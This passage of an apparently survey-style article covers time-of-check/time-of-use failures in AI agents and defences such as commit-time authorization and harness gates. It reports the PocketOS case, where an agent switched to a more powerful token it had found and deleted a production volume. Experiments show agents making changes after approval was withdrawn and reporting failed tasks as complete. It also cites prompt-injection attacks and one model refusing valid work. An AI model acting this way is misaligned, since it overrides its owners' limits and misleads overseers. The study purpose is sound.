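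The team then gave one agent a monitor that records changes to the page while the model is planning and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. Without the monitor, the agent failed each of the 14 cases at least once in ten attempts. With it, the agent never failed. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. The model can't account for a change that happens after it last observes the page.

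The monitor reduced the gap from around 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. It can't remove the gap, because browsers have no way to freeze a page or to combine a check and a click into one step. It can also cancel actions unnecessarily, since many pages change for harmless reasons such as a new advertisement.

### TOCTOU-Bench

When an agent calls several tools in a row, state can change between calls. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies this problem with a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed tasks about hidden malicious instructions and tasks that need only one tool call, which left 66. They labeled 56 of these as vulnerable because an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. For example, an agent that reads bank details from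 a file and then sends a payment is vulnerable if somebody can edit the file in between. The label means that a failure is possible, even if nobody has changed the file.

They tested three countermeasures on an agent that used GPT-4o:

- Prompt rewriting. Before the agent starts, a model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. For instance, it may add an instruction to confirm the facts immediately before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, perhaps because the tasks were so explicit that they left little choice of plan.
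- State integrity monitoring. GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the tools and labels each pair that could form a risky check and action. A monitor then follows the agent's calls, stops it before it completes a labeled pair and alerts the user. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
- Tool fusing. Software combines a labeled pair into a single tool, so the model doesn't have to read the first result before making the second call. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

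With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five across 66 tasks. The average gap fell by 95%.

The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which marked 55 of the agent's 66 plans as vulnerable. But at a 14% detection rate, the monitor would have flagged about eight of those 55, and eight is 12% of 66. If the 12% counts only the runs that the monitor flagged, the true share was much higher both before and after.

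Tool fusing had the clearest effect, but it is suitable only when the agent doesn't need to judge the first call's result before making the second. An agent that has to look at a volume's contents before deciding whether to delete it can't use a fused tool. A fused tool that sends two requests to a remote service also leaves a short gap between them.

### Conditional requests

To close the gap completely, the service that makes the change has to run the check itself, in the same step as the write. HTTP, the protocol behind most web APIs, has a standard way to request this. A server can give each version of a resource a tag. Suppose an agent reads ticket 42, receives the tag `"7"` and later sends:

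```
DELETE /tickets/42
If-Match: "7"
```

If somebody has changed the ticket in the meantime, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the request with the code 412. Fielding, who edited an earlier specification of these conditional requests, says they can prevent a "lost update", in which one client accidentally overwrites another's change. They are now part of a broader HTTP standard that the RFC Editor (2022) announced in June 2022.

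http.dev's *if match* advises a client that receives a 412 to fetch the resource again, reapply its change to the current version and send the request with the new tag. An agent could easily follow this advice too literally by copying the new tag into the same deletion. The server would accept the request, and the check would have protected nothing. The agent first has to read the new version and decide whether the ticket should still go.

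Jurkovikj has proposed rules that would make `If-Match` compulsory when agents change a resource. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which is not yet a standard. For now, an agent can use the header only where the service supports it.

Kubernetes has a similar feature for deletions. A program that calls the API directly can include an object's unique identifier as a precondition, so the deletion fails if somebody has deleted and recreated the claim `orders-db` since the agent last looked.

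A condition on the resource wouldn't have prevented the deletion in the timeline, because the manager withdrew the approval without changing the volume. Such a condition can also block a harmless action. For example, a new comment on ticket 42 may change the ticket's tag even though the comment is irrelevant to what the agent wants to do.

### Stale Terraform plans

An engineer can review a saved Terraform plan and let an agent apply it later, and Terraform checks whether its saved state has changed in between. Whenever Terraform saves a new snapshot of its state, it increases a counter called the serial. A saved plan records the serial of the snapshot it used, along with an identifier for that series of snapshots. A reply to kansberry in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that both must exactly match the latest snapshot when Terraform applies the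 plan. If the serial differs, Terraform rejects the plan as stale.

This also prevents an agent from applying the same plan twice after a partial failure. In another thread, *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user found that a plan was stale while Terraform was applying it and stayed stale after the process failed. An agent in this position would have to make a new plan, which would account for the changes that had succeeded.

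The test compares only Terraform's own records. *Showing what has changed on stale plan* notes that a plan can become stale without any meaningful change, for example after someone imports an existing resource into the state.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a plan made on Monday would replace an empty volume, and on Tuesday a colleague copies customer data onto it. The state file doesn't change, so on Wednesday Terraform accepts the plan and destroys the data. A new plan would detect a change to the volume's settings, but not the customer data.

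### Commit-time authorization

Neither of these safeguards covers a withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a stricter rule called commit-time authorization. Five conditions must hold at the moment the service saves the change:

- A live grant. Somebody with the authority to do so has approved the change and hasn't withdrawn the approval.
- Current premises. The facts behind the approval, such as the version of the ticket, are still true.
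- Completed dependencies. Any earlier steps that the change relies on, such as another worker's task, have finished.
- An exact match. The request has the same target, operation and contents as the change that was approved.
- An eligible path. The agent's route to the change is still open. For example, nobody has canceled the branch of the workflow that produced the request.

All five must hold for the same approval. The paper illustrates this with a request to change the status of ticket 42:

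1. An approver gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. An approver gives approval 4 for version 8.
4. Approval 4 is withdrawn, but approval 3 remains live.

A service that checks each fact separately would look for a live approval and find approval 3, then look for one that matches the current version and find approval 4.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
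|---|---|---|
| Still live | Yes | No |
| Given for the current version | No | Yes |

Both checks pass, but the change isn't authorized. Approval 3 was given before the edit, which might have been a customer's note that the problem had come back. Whoever gave approval 4 took the edit into account, but that approval is no longer in force.

The mistake is in the order of the logic. If *J* is an approval with its supporting facts and *c* is one of the conditions, the two rules are:

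```
Separate checks:            for every c, some J meets c
Commit-time authorization:  some J meets every c
```

To enforce the second rule, each service signs its fact together with an identifier for the approval it belongs to. The checker rejects any set with mixed identifiers. One complete set is enough, so the change could still go ahead after approval 4 was withdrawn if a second approver had also approved it at version 8. Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mixing only in constructed cases, so it may be rare in practice.

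Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, first looks for a complete set of facts. The service that stores the ticket then locks the relevant records so that no one can alter them, checks again, and saves the change before releasing the lock. If the same service holds the approvals, an approval can be withdrawn only before the second check, which then fails, or after the change is complete.

### Approvals that never covered the action

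Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories for three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all of these flaws.

In five of them, something changed after the approval. One flaw in OpenClaw let a user's approval of the command `sh ./script.sh` still apply after somebody had rewritten the script. Another let OpenClaw run a queued action even if the policy had become stricter since the approval.

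In the other 12 cases, the approval didn't cover what the product executed, even if nothing changed between the check and the action. Cursor showed users a command but hid its arguments. In OpenClaw, choosing "Allow Always" for one exact command also allowed the same program to run with other arguments. A Claude Code user could approve a plugin at one fixed version but get the latest code from a branch with the same name.

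Looking up the approval again wouldn't have helped in these 12 cases, because the approval was still valid. The product needed to compare the full action with what the user had approved. The advisories can't show how common either problem is, particularly as 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two on agents' time-of-check to time-of-use failures, one by Lilienthal and Hong and the other by Jiang and colleagues. Rashidi argues that several other weaknesses have the same root cause: software checks authorization once and then trusts it forever. For example, an agent may examine an outside tool's description only when it first connects, although the tool's owner can later change what the tool does.

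### Withdrawals after a passed check

In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro kept approvals and tickets in separate services and withdrew an approval at different times, without changing the ticket. The table shows what happened to the agent's pending change.

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the final check | Approval withdrawn after the final check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applied | Applied |
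| Condition on the ticket's version (`If-Match`) | Applied | Applied |
| Second look at both services | Refused | Applied |
| CommitGate with a single-use reservation | Refused | Refused |

Every combination gave the same result in all 15 runs, three with each of five models. All four methods applied the change when a valid approval existed.

In a related test, each service held all the relevant records. A final check of the resource let through nine of 12 unauthorized changes, including all three in which something changed after the check passed. Checking all five conditions under a lock let through none, with or without CommitGate, so a service that already does this as it writes doesn't need CommitGate to block such changes.

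LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, but it doesn't check whether the approval still holds when the tool runs. Santos-Grueiro set up 25 runs in which a relevant fact would change around the time of the approval, and 23 reached that point. In those 23 runs, LangChain applied all 28 pending changes without valid authority. With commit-time checks added, the system refused all 28.

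The model could not have prevented this, because LangChain executes an approved call without giving the model another turn. Some models are much less likely to act on an approval if they are told it has been withdrawn, but here that notice would have come too late.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In another LangChain test, each of the five models submitted two edits to a ticket together, and a person approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first edit moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was out of date. LangChain applied the second edit anyway, while the protected system refused it.

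The person may not have wanted that refusal. If the two edits concerned unrelated fields, the person probably meant to allow both. The test's policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, and it also blocked some changes because somebody had edited a field the model never read.

### Single-use reservations

When the approval and the ticket are in different services, neither service can lock the other's records. CommitGate uses a reservation, a signed permit for one exact change to one version of a resource. The approval service issues it with an expiry time. The ticket service accepts it once and uses it up in the same step as the write.

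A reservation stays valid even if somebody withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued. In one test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that would expire at tick 12. Somebody withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation until it expired. An organization that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately would need revocable reservations, or two services that coordinate each write.

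Short reservations limit this risk but may expire before the agent can use them. In a desktop test with 16 workers and reservations that lasted 100 milliseconds, almost no changes went through, because the client program typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation. In a later test on cloud servers, where each worker had its own process, more than 95% went through. A harness should request the reservation after the model has chosen its action, so that it doesn't expire while the model is planning.

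Longer reservations don't help when several agents want to change the same resource. When 16 workers held reservations for the same version, the first write created a new version and the other 15 failed.

CommitGate adds little delay. Its first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler authorizer's, and the whole process took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Both systems used reservations, so the comparison doesn't measure the delay from introducing them. Even 57 milliseconds would hardly matter to an agent that spends several seconds planning.

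### What the guarantee depends on

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that a protected service never saves a change without a complete, valid approval. The proof covers a simplified model of the system and relies on several assumptions:

- Every protected write passes through the protected service.
- The service performs the check and the write as one step.
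- The policy lists every fact that matters to the authorization.
- The services that supply those facts are honest, and no two approvals share an identifier.

The first assumption would have failed at PocketOS, because the agent called Railway's API directly and so would have bypassed a protected service elsewhere in the system. To meet the assumption, a company has to make sure the agent can't reach any credential that would let it make the change by another route.

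The second requirement is difficult to meet when another company runs the platform. A business could remove the agent's own permission to delete the volume and build a service that checks approvals before asking AWS to delete it. But the service's lock wouldn't extend to AWS, so somebody could still copy data onto the volume after the service checked it and before AWS deleted it.

The third depends on the people who write the policy. If they forget to require a separate backup, the service can approve deleting a company's only copy of its data. Santos-Grueiro's tests couldn't reveal such an omission, because the same policy determined both what the service should block and what counted as unauthorized.

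Making the policy broader to be safe can block legitimate work. In one test, the protected services completed all nine harmless cases when they checked only the facts relevant to each change, but refused all nine when they used a service-wide counter that made an approval stale after any change to the service.

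## Do agents run these checks and act on the answers?

A check prevents a mistake only if the agent chooses to run it, reads the answer correctly, and changes course if the answer is bad. An experiment that records only the final outcome can't show which step failed, because an agent that never checked and an agent that ignored the answer make the same wrong change. Several experiments from 2026 separate these steps, at least partly. Agents mostly respond well when they are told about a problem without asking, but they are much less reliable at looking for problems themselves.

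### Approvals that change during a task

Santos-Grueiro, who proposed commit-time authorization, also tested how agents behave when nothing blocks an outdated change. Five models each worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. Their instructions allowed the change only if the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through each task, the test software altered the approval or one of those conditions, for example by withdrawing the approval or moving the resource to a new version. The service would still apply any change the agent sent.

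Each task ran with two different alterations, so each model had 36 runs at each of three levels of information:

- No signal. Nothing alerted the agent to the change.
- Notice. The result of the agent's preparation step included a factual statement of what had changed.
- Status tool. The agent received no notice, but it could look up the current status at any time.

The table shows in how many runs the agent completed its task through an unauthorized change. The last column shows in how many runs an agent with the status tool used it after the alteration.

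| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 (answered runs only) | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Fable's counts cover only the runs that Anthropic's API answered. The API refused 107 of the model's 288 runs in this study under a cybersecurity rule that also catches harmless security work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs are an uneven sample of the tasks.

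The "no signal" column overstates how careless the models were, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no tool that could reveal the alteration and could avoid an unauthorized change only by not finishing. In the other 14, its ordinary tools for reading and waiting would have shown the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight of those 14 without authority, Sonnet nine, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable completed six of 11 answered runs without authority.

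A notice nearly eliminated the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet and Fable. Qwen failed 15 times, but in 12 of those cases it had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive, so those 12 don't show that it ignored a notice. Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the alteration. Across 34 such pairs for Sonnet, unauthorized completions fell from 29 without a signal to none with a notice.

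Agents could get the same kind of information from the status tool, but only if they called it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always called it, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet called it in a third of its runs, and its unauthorized completions fell only from 30 to 22.

For these two models, the difficulty seems to be choosing to check. Sonnet skipped the query in 24 runs and made an unauthorized change in 24, including two in which it didn't finish the task. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the query in two runs and made an unauthorized change in two. These totals are consistent with every agent that ran the query then behaving correctly, but they don't prove it.

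By the same arithmetic, however, at least three of Gemma's runs and at least four of Fable's included both a query and an unauthorized change. In those runs, the agents may have ignored the answer or asked only after making the change.

Checking didn't stop GPT-5.6 Sol or Sonnet from doing legitimate work. Both completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed, half of which included the status tool.

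Changing course can also mean finding another permitted way to finish. In a version of the experiment where the service refused outdated changes, each model had 42 runs in which this was possible, for example by completing a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol found a permitted way in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable succeeded in every run that its provider answered. Sonnet's low figure shows that a model can be good at avoiding unauthorized changes and still leave a lot of work undone.

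### The same models in other settings

The habit of checking doesn't seem to carry over well between settings. In a second experiment, Santos-Grueiro had agents fix old bugs in a Python library and publish the result to production. The release instructions included a command for looking up the status of the production approval. If an agent lost that approval, the instructions were to publish to staging, which had its own approval.

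GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each did four runs in which somebody withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it, without telling the agent. The service enforced the approval. No agent queried the status before first trying to publish, although GPT-5.6 Sol had used the status tool in 34 of 36 runs in the other experiment. When the service refused, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. In another 12 runs, the agents could see the withdrawal, and they published to staging every time.

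So these agents handled a refusal well, at least with a fallback written into their instructions. Twelve runs on two bugs can't explain why they didn't ask first. One possibility is that a command mentioned in release instructions is easier to overlook than a tool in the list that the harness gives the model. (Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to finish the coding work, so their runs say little about checking.)

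Agents did check in three simulated customer-service tasks: an address change, a return and a cancellation. Santos-Grueiro took the tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and added an approval that could lapse and a tool for checking its status. In one version, the approval lapsed when the agent first checked it, and the response reported the lapse. Qwen never checked, but the other four models did, and all four then held back the change.

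In another version, the approval lapsed immediately before the agent's first change to the database, so an earlier query could not have revealed it. The five models made unauthorized changes in 13 of 15 runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 13 full marks because it compares only the final state of the database. A developer who uses such a score to train or choose an agent would see no benefit from checking the approval at the last moment, and might even prefer an agent that skips the check, since it takes fewer steps.

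### Acting on an answer the agent already has

In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the model doesn't choose whether to check. It receives a record that the environment has already checked, along with the result, and must either commit the change or abort. The test used 54 artificial tasks, each run once with a valid record and four times with a faulty one. The environment flagged 215 of the 216 faulty records as invalid.

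| Model | Committed a flagged record | Committed a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (answered only) | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |

GPT-5.6 Sol committed almost none of the flagged records, but it also committed none of the valid ones, so its decisions hardly depended on the flag. Qwen had the opposite problem and committed nearly everything. Fable distinguished the two kinds of record best, committing 6% of the flagged ones and 79% of the valid ones.

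GPT-5.6 Sol's caution may be partly due to the test. The model's stated reason for refusing was that it needed to validate the record again, which the test didn't allow. The option to go ahead was also called `safe_commit`, which may have influenced some decisions. Still, an evaluation of how agents respond to failed checks needs to include plenty of checks that pass, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything will get a perfect score.

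### Trying a move in an exact copy

A status query returns a fact, while a preview returns a predicted outcome that the agent has to interpret. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models a nearly perfect preview. Before making a move, the agent could try it in an exact clone of the environment and see the result without changing the real one. The four kinds of task were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes onto targets, finding the way through a simulated home, and moving objects with a robot arm.

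| Model | Runs that used the clone | Success without access | Success with optional access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

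On average, six of the nine models did worse with the clone available. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every run and lost eight percentage points, the largest drop. But GPT-5 clearly improved on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%, even though it used the clone in only a fifth of those runs.

The paper's abstract reports that some agents use simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure comes from a separate set of questions about images, where GPT-5 never used the simulator and GPT-4o used it 0.2% of the time. The simulator for those questions was a video generator that could produce misleading pictures, so not using it may have been sensible. On the agent tasks, even the model that used the clone least did so in 7% of runs.

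Qian and colleagues also instructed the models to simulate each action before taking it. Average success fell on all four kinds of task, by more than it had with optional access. Part of the drop may come from the published test procedure, in which simulated and real moves both count toward a limited number of turns. An agent that simulates every move would have only about half its turns for real moves. A dry run in a cloud account also takes time and tokens, but it rarely counts toward a fixed limit on actions.

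The agents also had trouble using the simulation results. They often simulated, revised their plans and simulated again without making progress. Runs with more simulations tended to end worse, though harder puzzles probably prompt more simulations. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the failures by cause, so the exact breakdown is somewhat uncertain.

The clone was exact, so a bad preview can't explain these failures. For these models, an accurate preview was not enough to improve decisions. The experiment can't show how often a current agent would preview a deletion, since the models are old by the standards of late 2026 and Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. The stakes are also much lower than in losing a customer's database, because falling into the simulated lake only means failing a puzzle. An agent that sees little at stake might reasonably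 skip the preview.

### Checking before a retry

Agents check far more often after something has visibly gone wrong. Suppose an agent asks a service to open a support ticket and the request times out. The service may have opened the ticket but its reply never reached the agent, or it may never have received the request. If the agent tries again without checking, it may create a second ticket.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models respond when a change fails with an unclear error, using simulated services for billing, email, tickets, databases, social media and software deployment. The six strongest models usually looked up whether the change had taken effect. They did so in 96% of episodes when the service offered an up-to-date listing, and in 89% when the listing lagged behind.

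When the service had made the change and only the reply was missing, looking up the change worked very well. The six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of those episodes, while two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, did so in 18%.

The same habit failed when the original request was merely slow:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends a request to open a ticket |
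| Soon afterwards | The request times out, and the agent lists recent tickets and finds nothing |
| A few seconds later | The agent sends the request again, and the service opens a ticket |
| 90 s | The original request takes effect, and the service opens a second ticket |

In episodes like this, the strongest models created duplicates 56% of the time. They chose to check, and the listing was accurate, but they assumed that a ticket missing from it would never appear. No lookup could have distinguished a delayed ticket from one that would never appear. Li proves that an agent can't guarantee exactly one ticket through lookups unless it knows the longest time a request can remain pending.

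Some agents waited before retrying, but in all 123 episodes where the agent waited at least a minute, it still created a duplicate. Nearly all of these episodes involved a listing with a documented delay. The agents waited out that delay starting from the error, but they needed to start from when the original request would take effect, which was unknown.

Agents sometimes behaved better when they had no way to check. When a service had no listing, the strongest models asked a simulated human operator for help in 87% of episodes and created duplicates in 13%. With a listing available, the duplicate rate was around 30% for comparable changes. The operator always knew the truth, so the test overstates the benefit of asking. But an incomplete check can evidently do harm when agents rely on it instead of asking someone who knows more.

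The instructions affected how careful the agents were. Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Li removed that sentence for six of the models and compared the same episodes, looking at faults that a lookup could resolve. Without it, duplicates rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the stronger ones. An administrator can easily add such a sentence, though it seems to help the weaker models most, and one would hesitate to trust those with the job anyway.

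Agents showed no sign of taking more care when a mistake would be permanent. They repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones. The difference could be due to chance.

The agents' final reports usually didn't reveal their mistakes. In 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. To find out whether an agent's checks worked, a person has to look at the affected system or at a log the agent doesn't write.

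These high rates of checking probably don't apply to a first attempt at a destructive action. A timeout gives the agent an obvious reason to investigate, which it lacks when a deletion is about to succeed. For example, in Li's episodes where the network delivered a request twice and the agent saw only a normal success message, the strongest models ended up with duplicates 74% of the time.

Agents did take one precaution before any error prompted them. Some services accepted an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. The strongest models attached a key in 98% of episodes where the service accepted one, without being told to. When Li extended keys to every change that needed one, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents may adopt dry runs less readily, because a dry run needs a separate request and a decision about the result, while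 a key is one more field in a request the agent is already writing.

### Infrastructure repairs and live cloud accounts

Research on infrastructure agents covers how they misread checks more than how often they run them. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 combinations of model and harness 12 repair and deployment tasks, with full administrative rights on test systems. The benchmark scores the state of the system afterwards and doesn't count the checks agents run before acting.

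One task reproduces a real incident at a university computing center. Somebody had rebuilt a server, and its new cryptographic key didn't match the one in a central registry, which blocked client traffic. Some agents chose to check the registry but stopped when they saw the status "approved", as if it covered the underlying keys. That status summarized an older record, and the keys still didn't match.

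Another task shows how inspection can cause damage. The agent has to recover data from a database whose most recent changes are in a separate log. Opening the database in the usual way can make the software clean up that log and discard changes the agent needs. Of the 18 combinations, 13 made this kind of mistake at least once. Each combination had several attempts, so this isn't a failure rate, but it does show that the mistake is common among otherwise capable agents. They could have avoided it by copying the files before opening anything.

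Agents were also quick to stop once a system looked healthy. They passed 91.5% of the tests of whether the repair worked, but only 38.9% of the tests of whether they had cleaned up afterwards, for example by closing the incident record. The cleanup tests came from only two tasks. Even so, an agent that stops early after a repair may well do the same after a preflight check, and check nothing else once it learns it has permission.

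Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, used a test setup closer to a live cloud account. They connected four models to tools for real services, including Alibaba Cloud, and planted malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. When a model resisted, it had often noticed that the request could cause irreversible damage and asked for confirmation. Asking for confirmation is a kind of check, though it goes to a person instead of the cloud platform. The experiment measured how the models responded to attacks, not whether they used preflight checks.

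None of these studies measures how often agents use dry-run flags or permission queries in live cloud accounts. An organization could measure this for its own agents from the harness's record of tool calls. For each destructive call, it would look for an earlier check on the same target, then record what the check returned and what the agent did next. Cases in which the check reported a problem would be the most informative and probably the rarest, so the organization might have to create some in a test account.

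### The PocketOS deletion

Incidents on live systems can't supply a rate, but they do show what an unchecked action looks like. The PocketOS agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, it tried to fix the credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume and creating it again. Using the token it had found, it sent Railway's API a request containing this instruction:

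```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Nothing in the instruction identifies the environment or what the volume holds. The API carried it out at once, without asking for confirmation.

The outage lasted about 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. In the meantime, Crane spent a day helping car-rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

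Sources differ on the date of the deletion. In a post dated 25 April 2026, embedded in ForkLog's *AI Agent Cursor Deletes Startup's Database in Nine Seconds*, Crane writes that it happened "yesterday afternoon", which makes it Friday, 24 April. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. The same article places the deletion one day after an announcement on 23 April, which supports the 24th.

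Computing quotes the agent's explanation that it had neither checked whether other environments used the volume nor read Railway's documentation. The Verge warns readers to treat such details with caution because they come partly from the chatbot. The request itself is stronger evidence because Abdelwahab published it on Railway's behalf.

If the agent had checked, the result would have depended heavily on which check it chose:

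| Check | Likely answer | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this token permit deleting the volume? | Yes | No, and it might have encouraged the agent |
| Which environments use the volume? | Production | Yes, if the agent knew to leave production alone |
| Can the deletion be undone through the API? | Not by the customer | Probably, as a reason to stop and ask |
| Did Crane want the volume deleted? | No | Yes |

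It was easy to find out whether the deletion could be undone. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support forum thread about another customer's loss on 13 April, a Railway employee quotes the API documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the 48-hour recovery window for API deletions.

A written rule didn't prompt the agent to check either. In its explanation, the agent said it had violated an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them. (Git is a program for tracking changes to code.) Read literally, the rule didn't cover a request to a hosting provider, but the model could evidently connect it to the deletion once somebody asked. The models that Santos-Grueiro tested similarly honored a notice but didn't look for the same information themselves.

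A permission check probably would not have helped either in the later case Antipov reported, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook production for a test environment. The developer had given that agent unlimited rights, so the check would also have returned "yes".

The PocketOS agent received one unfavorable answer before the deletion, the credential mismatch, and responded by switching to a more powerful credential. After a refusal, the agents in the code-publishing experiment switched to staging, where they had permission to publish and which their instructions had named as the fallback. The service did not accept the staging approval for production. At PocketOS, nothing stopped the agent from using the token it had found.

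## What happens when the harness makes the check compulsory?

A developer can make an agent check its actions with either an instruction or a gate. An instruction such as "run `terraform plan` before every apply" gets the model to preview the change, but the model still decides whether to go ahead. A gate takes that decision away from the model, because the harness holds the tool call and runs it only if a check passes.

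Telling a model to check its actions can make it perform worse, as when Qian and colleagues told their models to simulate every move and success rates fell. A gate in the harness doesn't rely on the model to run the check or interpret the result. But someone has to define in advance what counts as passing, which is easier for "no deletions" than for "what the user wanted".

The harness should also choose the check's options. Otherwise an agent could use Terraform's `-target` to get a clean but partial plan. After a plan passes, the harness should apply only that saved plan, or the agent could get approval for one change and make another.

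### Harness rules and cloud policies

Permission from the harness is separate from permission from the cloud. Suppose a developer adds a rule that lets an agent run `aws ec2 delete-volume` without asking. The harness won't stop the command, but AWS still evaluates its own policies, which the harness doesn't read, and may refuse. Likewise, a role with permission to delete every volume in the account doesn't help an agent whose harness blocks the command.

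An agent can mistake a refusal by the harness for a refusal by AWS. If the harness blocks every command that starts with `aws ec2 delete-volume`, it also blocks the version with `--dry-run`. The agent may conclude that its AWS role lacks the permission and ask for a broader one. The error message should therefore identify the harness as the source of the refusal.

A harness rule also covers only the calls that pass through it. At PocketOS, a rule against deleting volumes could have stopped the agent but not somebody else's script using the same token, while a narrower token would have stopped both.

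Both layers miss some conflicts. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same virtual machine. One is trying to delete it permanently, and the other is trying to delete and recreate it. If the recreating agent deletes the machine first, the other agent's deletion fails, and that agent may keep retrying until it destroys the replacement. Both agents have permission for everything they do. The team's prototype, CloudWeaver, sits between the agents and the cloud provider. It checks each request against a shared record of resources and pending operations, then checks again just before sending it. The project is at an early stage and has only preliminary results.

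### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a gate called the Open Agent Passport (OAP). It has three inputs: the tool call that the model proposes, a passport and a policy. The passport is a signed record of what the agent may do and within what limits. The policy contains the rules for one type of action, such as payments. The gate goes through these steps:

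1. Refuse if the passport isn't active.
2. Refuse if the passport doesn't include this type of action.
3. Refuse if no policy is available for it.
4. Refuse if the identity checks behind the passport are weaker than the policy requires.
5. Test the call against each rule in the policy, and refuse if it breaks one.
6. Escalate to a person if the passport requires approval.
7. Otherwise, allow the call.

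If the passport limits payments to $100 and the agent tries to pay $500, the gate refuses the payment at the fifth step and returns the code `oap.limit_exceeded`. No model takes part in the decision, so persuasion can't change it. The gate also fails closed, meaning it refuses calls when the authorization service is down, unless the operator has chosen otherwise. The specification includes escalation, but the reference software doesn't implement it yet.

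The gate's decision is only as reliable as the values it tests. The amount in a payment request is the amount that will leave the account, so a limit on it restricts the actual payment. But one sample refund policy also requires a reason code from an approved list. If the model supplies that code, an approved code that is wrong for the refund can pass, much as a guessed tag passes the AWS policy simulator.

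Uchibeke's company, APort, tested the gate in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, despite a $5,000 prize. Some participants convinced the model to request the transfer, but the gate blocked it.

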